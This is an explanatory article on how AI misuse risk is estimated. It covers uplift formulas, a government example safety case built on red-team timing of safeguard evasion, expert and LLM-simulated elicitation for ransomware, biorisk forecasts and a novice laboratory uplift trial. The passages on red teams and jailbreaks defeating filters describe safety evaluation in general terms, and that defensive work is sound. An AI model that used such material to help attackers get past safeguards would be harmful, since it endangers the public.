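# False Precision and Uncertain Parameters in Estimates of AI Misuse Risk

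## How a misuse risk figure is calculated

AI misuse risk is the harm that people may do on purpose with help from an AI model, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a dangerous pathogen. A developer about to release a capable model has to judge whether that risk is small enough, and one way is to calculate a figure. The developer multiplies the number of attempts people will make by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a successful attempt does. The developer does this once for a world without the model, which gives the baseline risk, and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm the release would add. Nobody has measured most of these quantities directly, so the figure rests largely on expert judgement, and researchers disagree about how much a release decision should depend on it.

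A misuse risk figure can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems. It lists four components of a safety case: an objective to meet, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is treated as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The paper's sample objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million.

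The developer of a weak model can argue that the model lacks the ability to help anyone cause serious harm. Once tests show that a model has this ability, the argument has to rest on safeguards, the measures that keep users from getting harmful help, such as refusals, filters and account bans. Safeguard tests don't measure harm directly, so a developer may know that skilled testers needed nine hours to get past a filter without knowing how many attacks the filter will prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, addressed this problem in May 2025 with an example safety case, written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that an "uplift model", a formula, turns the test results, together with estimates about attackers, into expected harm. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that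 a person gains from an AI model.

### The claim and the threshold

The example safety case considers an imaginary developer and a single route to catastrophe, in which novices try to make a pandemic pathogen with advice from an AI assistant. Its top-level claim is that the assistant does not raise risk from a given class of pathways above a threshold T. The developer argues that only the novice pathway could push the risk above T, that this pathway stays below T while the safeguards work and the developer corrects any dangerous deployment within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The calculated figure supports only the second of these claims. Deciding whether another pathway matters more requires expert judgement.

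T is a risk threshold, the level of expected harm above which the developer says it will not deploy the model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that company safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but none for the harm that would follow. They would prefer a limit closer to the one in aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

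Expected harm here means the long-run average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $100 million loss and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion loss both come to $1 million a year, so a threshold on expected harm treats them alike. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective treats them differently because it applies only to events above a certain size. The two kinds of limit are easy to mix up. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare their estimates of added cybercrime with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's SB-53 law. They acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total over many attacks.

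### The formula

The uplift model in the example safety case is a subtraction:

$$U(\text{post}) = R(\text{post}) - R(\text{none})$$

R(none) is the yearly risk if the developer releases no assistant. R(post) is the yearly risk with the assistant released and its safeguards on ("post" is short for post-mitigation). Each R is a product:

$$R(\text{none}) = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

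$$R(\text{post}) = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage per success. The integral is the average probability that an attempt succeeds. In it, *p*(*t*) is the probability of success if the attacker puts in time *t*, and *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) describes how common each amount of time is. If half of all attempts last a month and have no chance of success, while the other half last a year and have a 0.2% chance, the average probability is 0.1%.

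R(none) has to use the curve for a world without the assistant. If it used *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the curve for an assistant without safeguards, the subtraction would make every release appear to leave risk unchanged or reduce it, because in this model safeguards can only slow attackers down.

The safeguards come in through time. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day when nothing stands in the way, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time the attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Then

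$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

In an example with invented values, an attacker who makes 10 requests a day needs 20 days to make 200. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the probability of success that an unhindered attacker reaches in 20, and an attacker who gives up after a month never reaches it.

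In this model, safeguards reduce harm only by taking up attackers' time until some of them give up. A safeguard that can eventually be broken would not reduce harm at all if attackers had unlimited patience, so the experts' guess about how long people persist is as important as the safeguard test.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected attempts per year | Threat-model experts |
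| *D* | Expected damage per success | Threat-model experts |
| *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) | How long attackers persist | Threat-model experts |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success without the assistant | Threat-model experts |
| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards | The same experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Requests per unit of time | The same experts, using capability tests |
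| *E*(*r*) | Extra time that safeguards cost | Red team |

A red team is a group that the developer pays to attack its own system. In the example, its members are contractors and members of the public who enter a bounty programme. They try to extract a useful answer to each of a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long that takes. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the risk estimate and hold no shares in the company, so they gain nothing by failing. They may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. These conditions lower the measured evasion time and raise the risk figure, which is the safe direction for an error.

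*E*(*r*) is thus the best-supported input, but the model multiplies its effect by some of the least-supported ones. Both *a* and *D* are single expected values outside the integral, so if the experts' estimate of the number of attempts is ten times too low, the calculated added risk is also ten times too low, however carefully the red team worked.

*a* and *D* are also the same in R(none) and R(post). In other words, the assistant can make an attempt more likely to succeed, but it cannot tempt anyone to try who would otherwise have stayed at home, and it cannot make a successful attack worse. Other models drop this restriction. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage as separate factors. In the companion study on hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), experts estimated AI's effect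 on the number of attackers, on the attempts per attacker and on the impact. Anterola and colleagues write the added harm for each type of attack as

$$\Delta E[H] = N_{\text{AI}} \times P_{\text{AI}} \times h_{\text{AI}} - N_0 \times P_0 \times h_0$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the probability of success and *h* the harm per success, with AI and without. All three may change, although in their central calculations they let AI raise only the first two. The price of this freedom is more numbers to guess. Holding *a* and *D* fixed halves the guessing about them, at the cost of ruling out by construction two ways in which a model could do harm.

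### The six assumptions

The example safety case lists the assumptions behind its formula, concedes that some are false, and argues that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks, the minimum that counts as an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
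4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if there were no safeguards, and simply spend longer on them.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing much from more.

Assumption 4 keeps *a* and *D* constant, and it seems hard to make conservative without a separate estimate of how many new attackers a capable assistant would attract. Independence matters less to the figure than one might expect. If one published jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) helps many attackers at once, successes will cluster and a bad year can be worse, but the yearly average is unchanged as long as each attempt's chance of success stays the same.

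### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer expects 10 attempts a year at some harmful act. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A success does $100 million of damage. With the model available and its safeguards on, the chance of success rises to 0.2%. The uplift factor is the probability of success with the model divided by the probability without it, which here is 2. The developer's risk threshold is $2 million of added expected harm a year.

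Since *a*, *D* and the baseline probability appear in both terms of the subtraction, the formula shortens to

$$\text{added risk} = a \times p_{\text{none}} \times (\text{uplift factor} - 1) \times D$$

which gives 10 × 0.001 × (2 − 1) × $100 million = $1 million a year. The "minus one" removes the harm that would have happened anyway. Baseline risk is $1 million a year and risk with the model is $2 million, and the threshold applies to the difference. The added risk is half of what the developer allows. On these figures it releases the model.

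### Chance, ignorance and false precision

In the example, each year has either no successful attack or, rarely, one that costs $100 million, so no year ever has a loss of $1 million. Even with the model available, about 98 years in 100 pass without a successful attack. This chance variation would remain even if every input were exactly right.

Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is different from chance variation. The baseline chance of 0.1% is an estimate, and the true value could be 0.02% or 0.5%. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines*, a paper from health economics, calls this a second-order uncertainty, because the probabilities that govern the outcomes are themselves uncertain. Research can reduce it, but no research can predict which year the attack will come. In misuse risk, though, chance variation makes it hard to learn from past attacks.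 Ten years without a successful attack would have a probability of about 90% if the chance per attempt were 0.1%, and about 82% if it were 0.2%, so such a decade would hardly help anyone decide whether the model had doubled the risk.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the true value of an input, while structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right form. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of energy modelling, gives the cost of a solar panel as an example of an uncertain value and the mathematical form of people's preferences as an example of an uncertain structure. In the worked example, whether there are 10 or 15 attempts a year is a parameter question, but whether that number may rise when the model comes out is a structural one. Suppose the release doubles it to 20. Risk with the model becomes 20 × 0.002 × $100 million = $4 million, the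 added risk is $3 million, and the developer should not release. A perfect estimate of today's 10 attempts would not have revealed the problem, because the formula has no term for a change in the number of attempts.

Every input in the example is a point estimate, a single number given for an uncertain quantity. Murray and colleagues instead ask their experts for a most likely value and an interval around it. A point estimate can leave out a lot of uncertainty. In one real test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 trials. That is a 20% success rate, but Anterola and colleagues give the exact statistical interval as roughly 3% to 56%.

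False precision is stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Decimal places are a familiar sign of it. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, for a model with strong hacking ability, the effective exposure would have to fall to about 0.74% of that of a public release to keep the added harm under $500 million a year. The calculation uses an estimate of global cybercrime damage whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, along with several values the researchers chose themselves, and they describe the percentage as illustrative. A round number can also be falsely precise. If a developer estimates the harm at $1 million a year and releases the model because its limit is $2 million, it is relying on the true harm being no more than twice the estimate.

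## Expert estimates of how many people will attack, and how often

The expected number of attempts in a year, *a*, has the weakest evidence of any input to the uplift model. Red teams can time how long a filter holds out, and researchers can run trials of whether an assistant helps novices do better laboratory work, but nobody can run a trial of how many people will decide to commit a crime next year. Researchers therefore ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published in December 2025. For one of the nine, they set out in full how they estimated the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker.

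### Counting people who hide

Attackers publish very little about how they work, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can only report attacks they have noticed. The formula requires a count of all attempts, including failures, most of which leave no public record. Murray and colleagues also found that sources gave widely different values for supposedly the same statistic.

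Estimates of how often people attack depend partly on what counts as an attempt. According to one of the study's sources, there were 493 million attempts worldwide in 2022 to use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If about 3,000 people were carrying out these attacks, each would have made around 160,000 attempts that year for a handful of successes. The 493 million probably includes every malicious email or every automated scan for weak systems. Any definition works as long as the estimated chance of success uses the same one. An expert who counts scans as attempts but estimates the chance of success for a hands-on break-in could overstate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

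The fully worked case concerns criminal groups of about ten skilled people who use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers first estimated how many such groups there would be without useful AI. They started with the number of affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that an operator supplies, and reduced it step by step.

| Step | Assumption | Number left |
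|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware operators | Three operators with 150 each, five with 50 each | 700 |
| Groups of about ten skilled people | One third | About 200 |
| Groups that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Groups that both lock and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Groups that break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

Publishing the chain lets readers check each step, and several are questionable. The same document estimates that about 80 operators are active, but the chain counts affiliates for only eight. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the starting total would be 1,420 and the answer would double. The 40% figure for locking and stealing data comes from one source, while other sources the researchers cite report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 83% would make the answer 19. The last step applies a share of attacks to groups, which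 is correct only if all groups attack equally often.

The researchers gave a range of 1 to 40 for the result. They got the low end by setting all the fractions low and the high end by setting them all high, but they kept the 700 fixed both times. The range therefore reflects uncertainty about the fractions but not about the 700 they multiply.

The researchers estimated attempts per group from the time an attack takes and from records of successful attacks. An average attack on a small firm would take about five person-days, so a group with six people attacking full-time could manage six a week. The researchers thought a group of ten would struggle to organise that many and settled on three, or about 150 a year, which they called the realistic limit. Working back from known successes gave 350 a year. They chose a range of 75 to 500, with 200 as the most likely value, although that is above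 their own limit. Ten groups making 200 attempts each comes to 2,000 attempts a year. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for groups and attempts per group gives 75, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000.

Estimates are even harder to make for an entirely new kind of attack. Murray and colleagues imagine script kiddies, amateurs who run other people's hacking tools, attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and an expert who believes that AI will triple it still gets zero. The subtraction R(post) − R(none) still works, with R(none) equal to zero, but someone has to estimate the number of attackers directly, with no past attacks to go on. The novice pathway in AISI's example safety case comes close to this situation, since there is no record of a novice starting a pandemic on purpose.

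### Two rounds of questions

To estimate what AI would change, the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical judgements and ranges from people who know a subject. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked only on the ransomware case, which had ten factors to estimate. Six of these were the chances that an attacker would get through a particular stage of an attack.

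The experts estimated what attackers would do with full access to a hypothetical AI system rather than a particular model. They assumed the system could complete a given test problem and every easier one. The problems came from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, with five problems for each factor.

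Each estimate consisted of four numbers: a best guess, a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. Experts chose their own confidence level instead of being asked for, say, a 90% range, because earlier research suggests that this reduces systematic errors in how sure people claim to be. They first worked alone and wrote down their reasons. They then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Afterwards each expert gave a final set of numbers, again alone.

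The researchers turned each expert's numbers into a curve that shows how likely the expert thinks each value is. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which never leaves the range from 0 to 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities they used the PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a lowest possible value *a*, a highest possible value *b* and a most likely value *m*. (This *a* is not the number of attempts.) Its mean is

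$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

The expert supplies *m*. A computer adjusts *a* and *b* until the share of the area under the curve between the expert's lowest and highest plausible values matches the confidence the expert stated.

In the worked example, suppose an expert thinks 10 attempts a year is most likely and is certain that the true number is between 1 and 40. The mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = 13.5, which raises the added risk from $1 million to $1.35 million a year, although the expert's best guess is still 10. On this curve there is also about an 18% chance of more than 20 attempts, the point at which the added risk passes the developer's $2 million threshold.

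People who give a single best guess tend to report the most likely value, not the mean, according to elicitation research that Murray and colleagues cite. The number of attackers can't fall below zero but can be very large, so its probability distribution is usually skewed upward, with a mean above the most likely value. A formula that uses only best guesses for the number of attackers will therefore usually give too low an estimate.

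The researchers combined the factors using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show the spread of the result. Each draw picks one of the nine experts at random and takes every input from that person, so each expert's estimates stay together. For example, if one expert expects 5 groups making 100 attempts each and another expects 20 groups making 400 each, their totals are 500 and 8,000 attempts, which average 4,250. If the computer drew the two inputs independently, half the draws would pair one expert's low number with the other's high one, and the average would drop to 3,125.

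### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the imagined AI system became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The researchers point out that some of this could be an effect of the scale, since a probability cannot exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no fixed limit.

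The discussion suggests that the experts also genuinely disagreed. Some argued that AI cannot remove the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware affiliate, which is getting a criminal organisation to accept you. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator by reusing old ransomware code that anyone can download, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. Some objected that a group needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. Another possibility was that AI would bring in no new criminals and that existing groups would turn to smaller firms.

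The experts agreed more about how many attacks AI would let a group attempt than about how many the group would choose to attempt. Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them takes up most of a group's time, and AI could shorten that work drastically. But a group that can attack more often may not want to, because more attacks draw more attention, and experts in computer security don't necessarily know how much risk of arrest a criminal will accept.

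Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that the range always widened as the distance grew, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. At the low end, the width of an expert's range had almost no relation to how far the expert was from the group, yet the simulation draws on all nine experts equally. A high correlation doesn't show that an expert is right, since the whole group may be far from the truth.

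Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value for one factor that was a third of the baseline the researchers had supplied. Taken literally, this would mean that AI makes criminals less effective. Another expert gave the same answer for a factor whether the AI system could solve only the easiest problem or all of them. Because there were nine experts, each one's answer determines a ninth of the draws for that factor.

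### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model instead of a human panel. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with descriptions of five imaginary specialists, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. They had both kinds of panel for ransomware, so they could compare them.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', differing by no more than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If two quantities that are multiplied together are each 70% too low, their product is about eleven times too small (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In the full ransomware model, the human panel's estimate of how much AI raises total risk was in some places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

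No record of actual AI-assisted harm is good enough to show which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the simulated figures may be systematically too low. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because giving one language model five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions. At least one description introduced a bias by telling the defensive security specialist to make conservative estimates of what attackers can do. Some simulated estimates fell when the imagined AI system became more capable, even though, according to the prompt, the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

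In two of the scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, the calculated risk was lower with current AI than with no AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model's stated reason that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the PERT formula, the limits of a range affect its mean. A baseline of 10 attackers with limits of 1 and 40 has a mean of 13.5. If the estimate with AI is also 10, but with limits of 5 and 15, the mean is 10. The calculated risk drops by about a quarter solely because the range changed.

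### Asking for the whole risk

Researchers can also ask experts for the final figure directly instead of multiplying separate estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI systems had reached certain capabilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3% without conditions. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and increased by similar amounts for some other capabilities. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

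An epidemic of that size kills at least 100,000 people, so 0.3% corresponds to at least 300 expected deaths a year and 1.5% to at least 1,500. The difference, 1,200, is not a reliable estimate of the added expected harm of an uplift model, for two reasons. First, "human-caused", read literally, could include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Second, the 0.3% is a forecast for the 2028 that the experts expected, so it already includes any AI progress they foresaw, whereas a baseline risk describes a world without the model.

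Most of the experts also wrongly expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5% estimate had therefore been met, and anyone who still quoted the 0.3% was relying on a failed forecast of AI progress.

Medians also hide how much experts disagree. If five experts answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median would be 0.3% and the mean about 1.3%. Expected harm depends on the mean if each expert counts equally. If the most alarmed expert had answered 1% instead of 5%, the mean would fall to about 0.5%, but the median would not change. The institute's chart of the capability forecasts shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. This interval shows how much the median might change with a different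 sample of experts, and it can be narrow even when individual answers differ widely.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. Superforecasters may deserve more trust, since they were also more accurate than experts when the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared both groups' forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial. But that trial tested forecasts of laboratory skill, and no trial tests forecasts of how many people will want to use that skill.

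The 2025 study also covered safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if protections were also in place. Relative to the original 0.3%, the protections cut the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. The lower estimate assumed that AI companies would keep their models' weights private and defend the models against jailbreaks, and that the law would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer cannot credit its own filters with the whole reduction, because part of it depends on legislation.

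*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds its estimate up from parts, using historical cases and expert judgement. It puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% with AI assistance. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, compared with fivefold in the forecasting study. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for this work.

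The case for asking about parts is that narrow questions are easier to think about and leave less room for experts to imagine different situations. The answers also show which input the experts disagree on. But if experts agree about every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula that joins the parts. The organisers chose that formula, so a calculation that uses it alone leaves this disagreement out of its range. Asking the same people for both the parts and the total would show how far their own totals differ from the calculated ones. SaferAI's panel considered ransomware and the Forecasting Research Institute's considered epidemics, so their results can't settle which way of asking works better.

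### Attackers who respond

The most serious objection to a figure for *a* is that attackers adjust how often they attack as conditions change, and this would hold even if experts agreed on the figure. Engineers use fixed failure rates for pumps and valves because a pump's chance of failing doesn't depend on how well its backup works. The number of attempted attacks, however, depends on what an attempt costs, what it brings in and how well the targets defend themselves, and a capable AI model can change all three.

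Suppose a successful attack in the worked example earns the attacker $20 million, and an attempt costs $30,000 in time and tools. Without the model, the chance of success is 0.1%, so an attempt earns $20,000 on average, and anyone who calculates this would not try. With the model, the chance is 0.2% and an attempt earns $40,000 on average. Attacking is now profitable, so people who had no interest before have a reason to start. Even if they only double the number of attempts, the added risk exceeds the developer's threshold.

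The number of attacks can also fall as firms that lose money spend more on defence, attackers use up the easiest targets, and governments step in when losses become conspicuous. The records that Murray and colleagues collected on LockBit show how fast conditions change. Its American victims paid about $53,000 per attack on average between 2020 and mid-2023. Police disrupted the operation in February 2024, and the average payout was around $30,000 that year and about $5,000 in 2025. But after the disruption, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. An estimate made in 2023 from good data would have been too high for LockBit's later payouts and too low for the later number of groups.

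SaferAI's models let the number of attackers change with AI capability but hold defences constant, because the researchers think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The simulation also does not link the number of attacks to their profit within one expert's draws. Modellers could add such a link, but someone would have to estimate its strength, and there is less evidence for that than for the number of attackers. An expert who gives only a total can allow for profit and defences informally, but nobody can then check whether they did.

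The same dispute arose earlier over bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk with an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and objected that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. It recommended models in which terrorists observe the country's defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. It also criticised the assessment for including far more detail than the data could support, and advised the department not to base decisions on it until the faults had been corrected.

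Fixed probabilities can overstate how much a defense reduces risk, because attackers can change their plans in response. Suppose a probability tree assigns a 60% chance to terrorists choosing germ A and a 40% chance to their choosing germ B, and the two would do equal damage. A perfect vaccine against A appears to remove 60% of the risk. If the terrorists know about the vaccine and can obtain B just as easily, it removes almost none. Estimates of how much an AI model's safeguards reduce risk can have the same problem, because an attacker who meets a strong filter may switch to another company's model.

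Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who defended the department's approach, argued in *Risk Analysis* in 2010 that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk and that probabilistic methods still had a place. A probability can express the analyst's uncertainty about what a terrorist will choose, even if the terrorist chooses deliberately, and an expert estimating it can take the defences into account. Models of strategic choice also require guesses about what the attackers want and how much they know.

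This argument works for one state of the world at a time. When defences change or a new AI model comes out, the old probability no longer applies and the experts have to give a new one. An uplift model therefore needs two estimates of the number of attempts, but AISI's example safety case uses one.

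## Measuring uplift factors and chances of success

For the uplift factor, unlike the number of attempts, researchers can run a trial. They divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and AI models. If *x*<sub>1</sub> of the *n*<sub>1</sub> people with AI succeed, and *x*<sub>0</sub> of the *n*<sub>0</sub> people without it, then

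$$\text{uplift factor} = \frac{x_1/n_1}{x_0/n_0}$$

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If volunteers chose their own group, more capable people might prefer the AI group, and the ratio would partly reflect their ability.

Uplift is hard to measure because attempts at dangerous tasks rarely succeed. In the worked example, the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce about one success without the model and two with it, and luck could easily reverse that. Researchers would need about 26,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling with a one-sided test at the 5% level. They therefore test easier tasks, and any estimate for the hard task then depends on an argument that the results carry over.

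### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and each could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. Both groups had equipment, materials and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The five tasks together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

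The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, which taken literally means that language models made novices about a fifth less likely to succeed. But if one more person with a language model had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18.

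A standard approximation shows why the ratio is so unstable. The 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

$$k = e^{1.96\,s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

With four and five successes, *s* is about 0.65 and *k* is about 3.6, and the approximation gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues, who used a more exact method, report 0.24 to 2.62. The terms 1/4 and 1/5 make up nearly all of the sum, so recruiting ten times as many people would not narrow the interval if the number of successes stayed the same.

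So the data are compatible with language models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by two and a half. The doubling that the developer assumes in the worked example is well inside this interval, while a fivefold increase is well outside it. In that example, the added risk is $1 million × (uplift factor − 1), and the developer can release the model as long as the factor is no higher than 3. The whole interval is below 3. The trial measured something other than the factor in the formula, though a developer could still present the result as evidence for release.

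The trial was also less able to detect a real effect than planned. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and better evidence against anything much larger.

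### Task by task

The separate tasks had more successes, so their ratios are somewhat firmer.

| Task | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measuring skill | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
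| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, the group succeeded about six days sooner on average.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. The model allows for some tasks being harder than others and some people being more skilled, and it lets evidence from one task inform the estimates for the rest. It gives an uplift factor of 1.32 for the core sequence and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind that the trial did not include. The 95% interval for the typical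 task runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the model puts the probability that the true factor is above 1 at about 86%. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different quantities.)

The Bayesian estimate makes better use of the data than the raw 0.79, but its interval still includes both a modest reduction and a more than twofold increase. It also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for the data from each to inform the estimates for the others. A developer who reported 1.42 in a safety case without the interval would give a false impression of precision.

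Multiplying the internet-only group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. The rates can't simply be multiplied because people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, and someone good at one task was probably good at the others. Multiplying the rates for both groups gives an uplift factor of about 1.6, but counting the people who completed all three tasks gives 0.79. Anyone who estimates an attacker's chance of success by multiplying the rates for single steps needs to know how strongly success at one step is correlated with success at the others.

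### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before anyone knew it. Their median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% with the internet only, nearly twice the actual rate, and 27% with language models, about five times the actual rate.

| Group | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
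|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists were furthest away, with the biosecurity experts in between. The institute warns that the groups are small and the differences between them noisy. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the ratio between their two medians is the smallest and the closest to the trial's. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to the uplift individual forecasters expected. A risk formula needs both the baseline chance and the uplift factor, and a forecaster who estimates one well may not estimate the other well.

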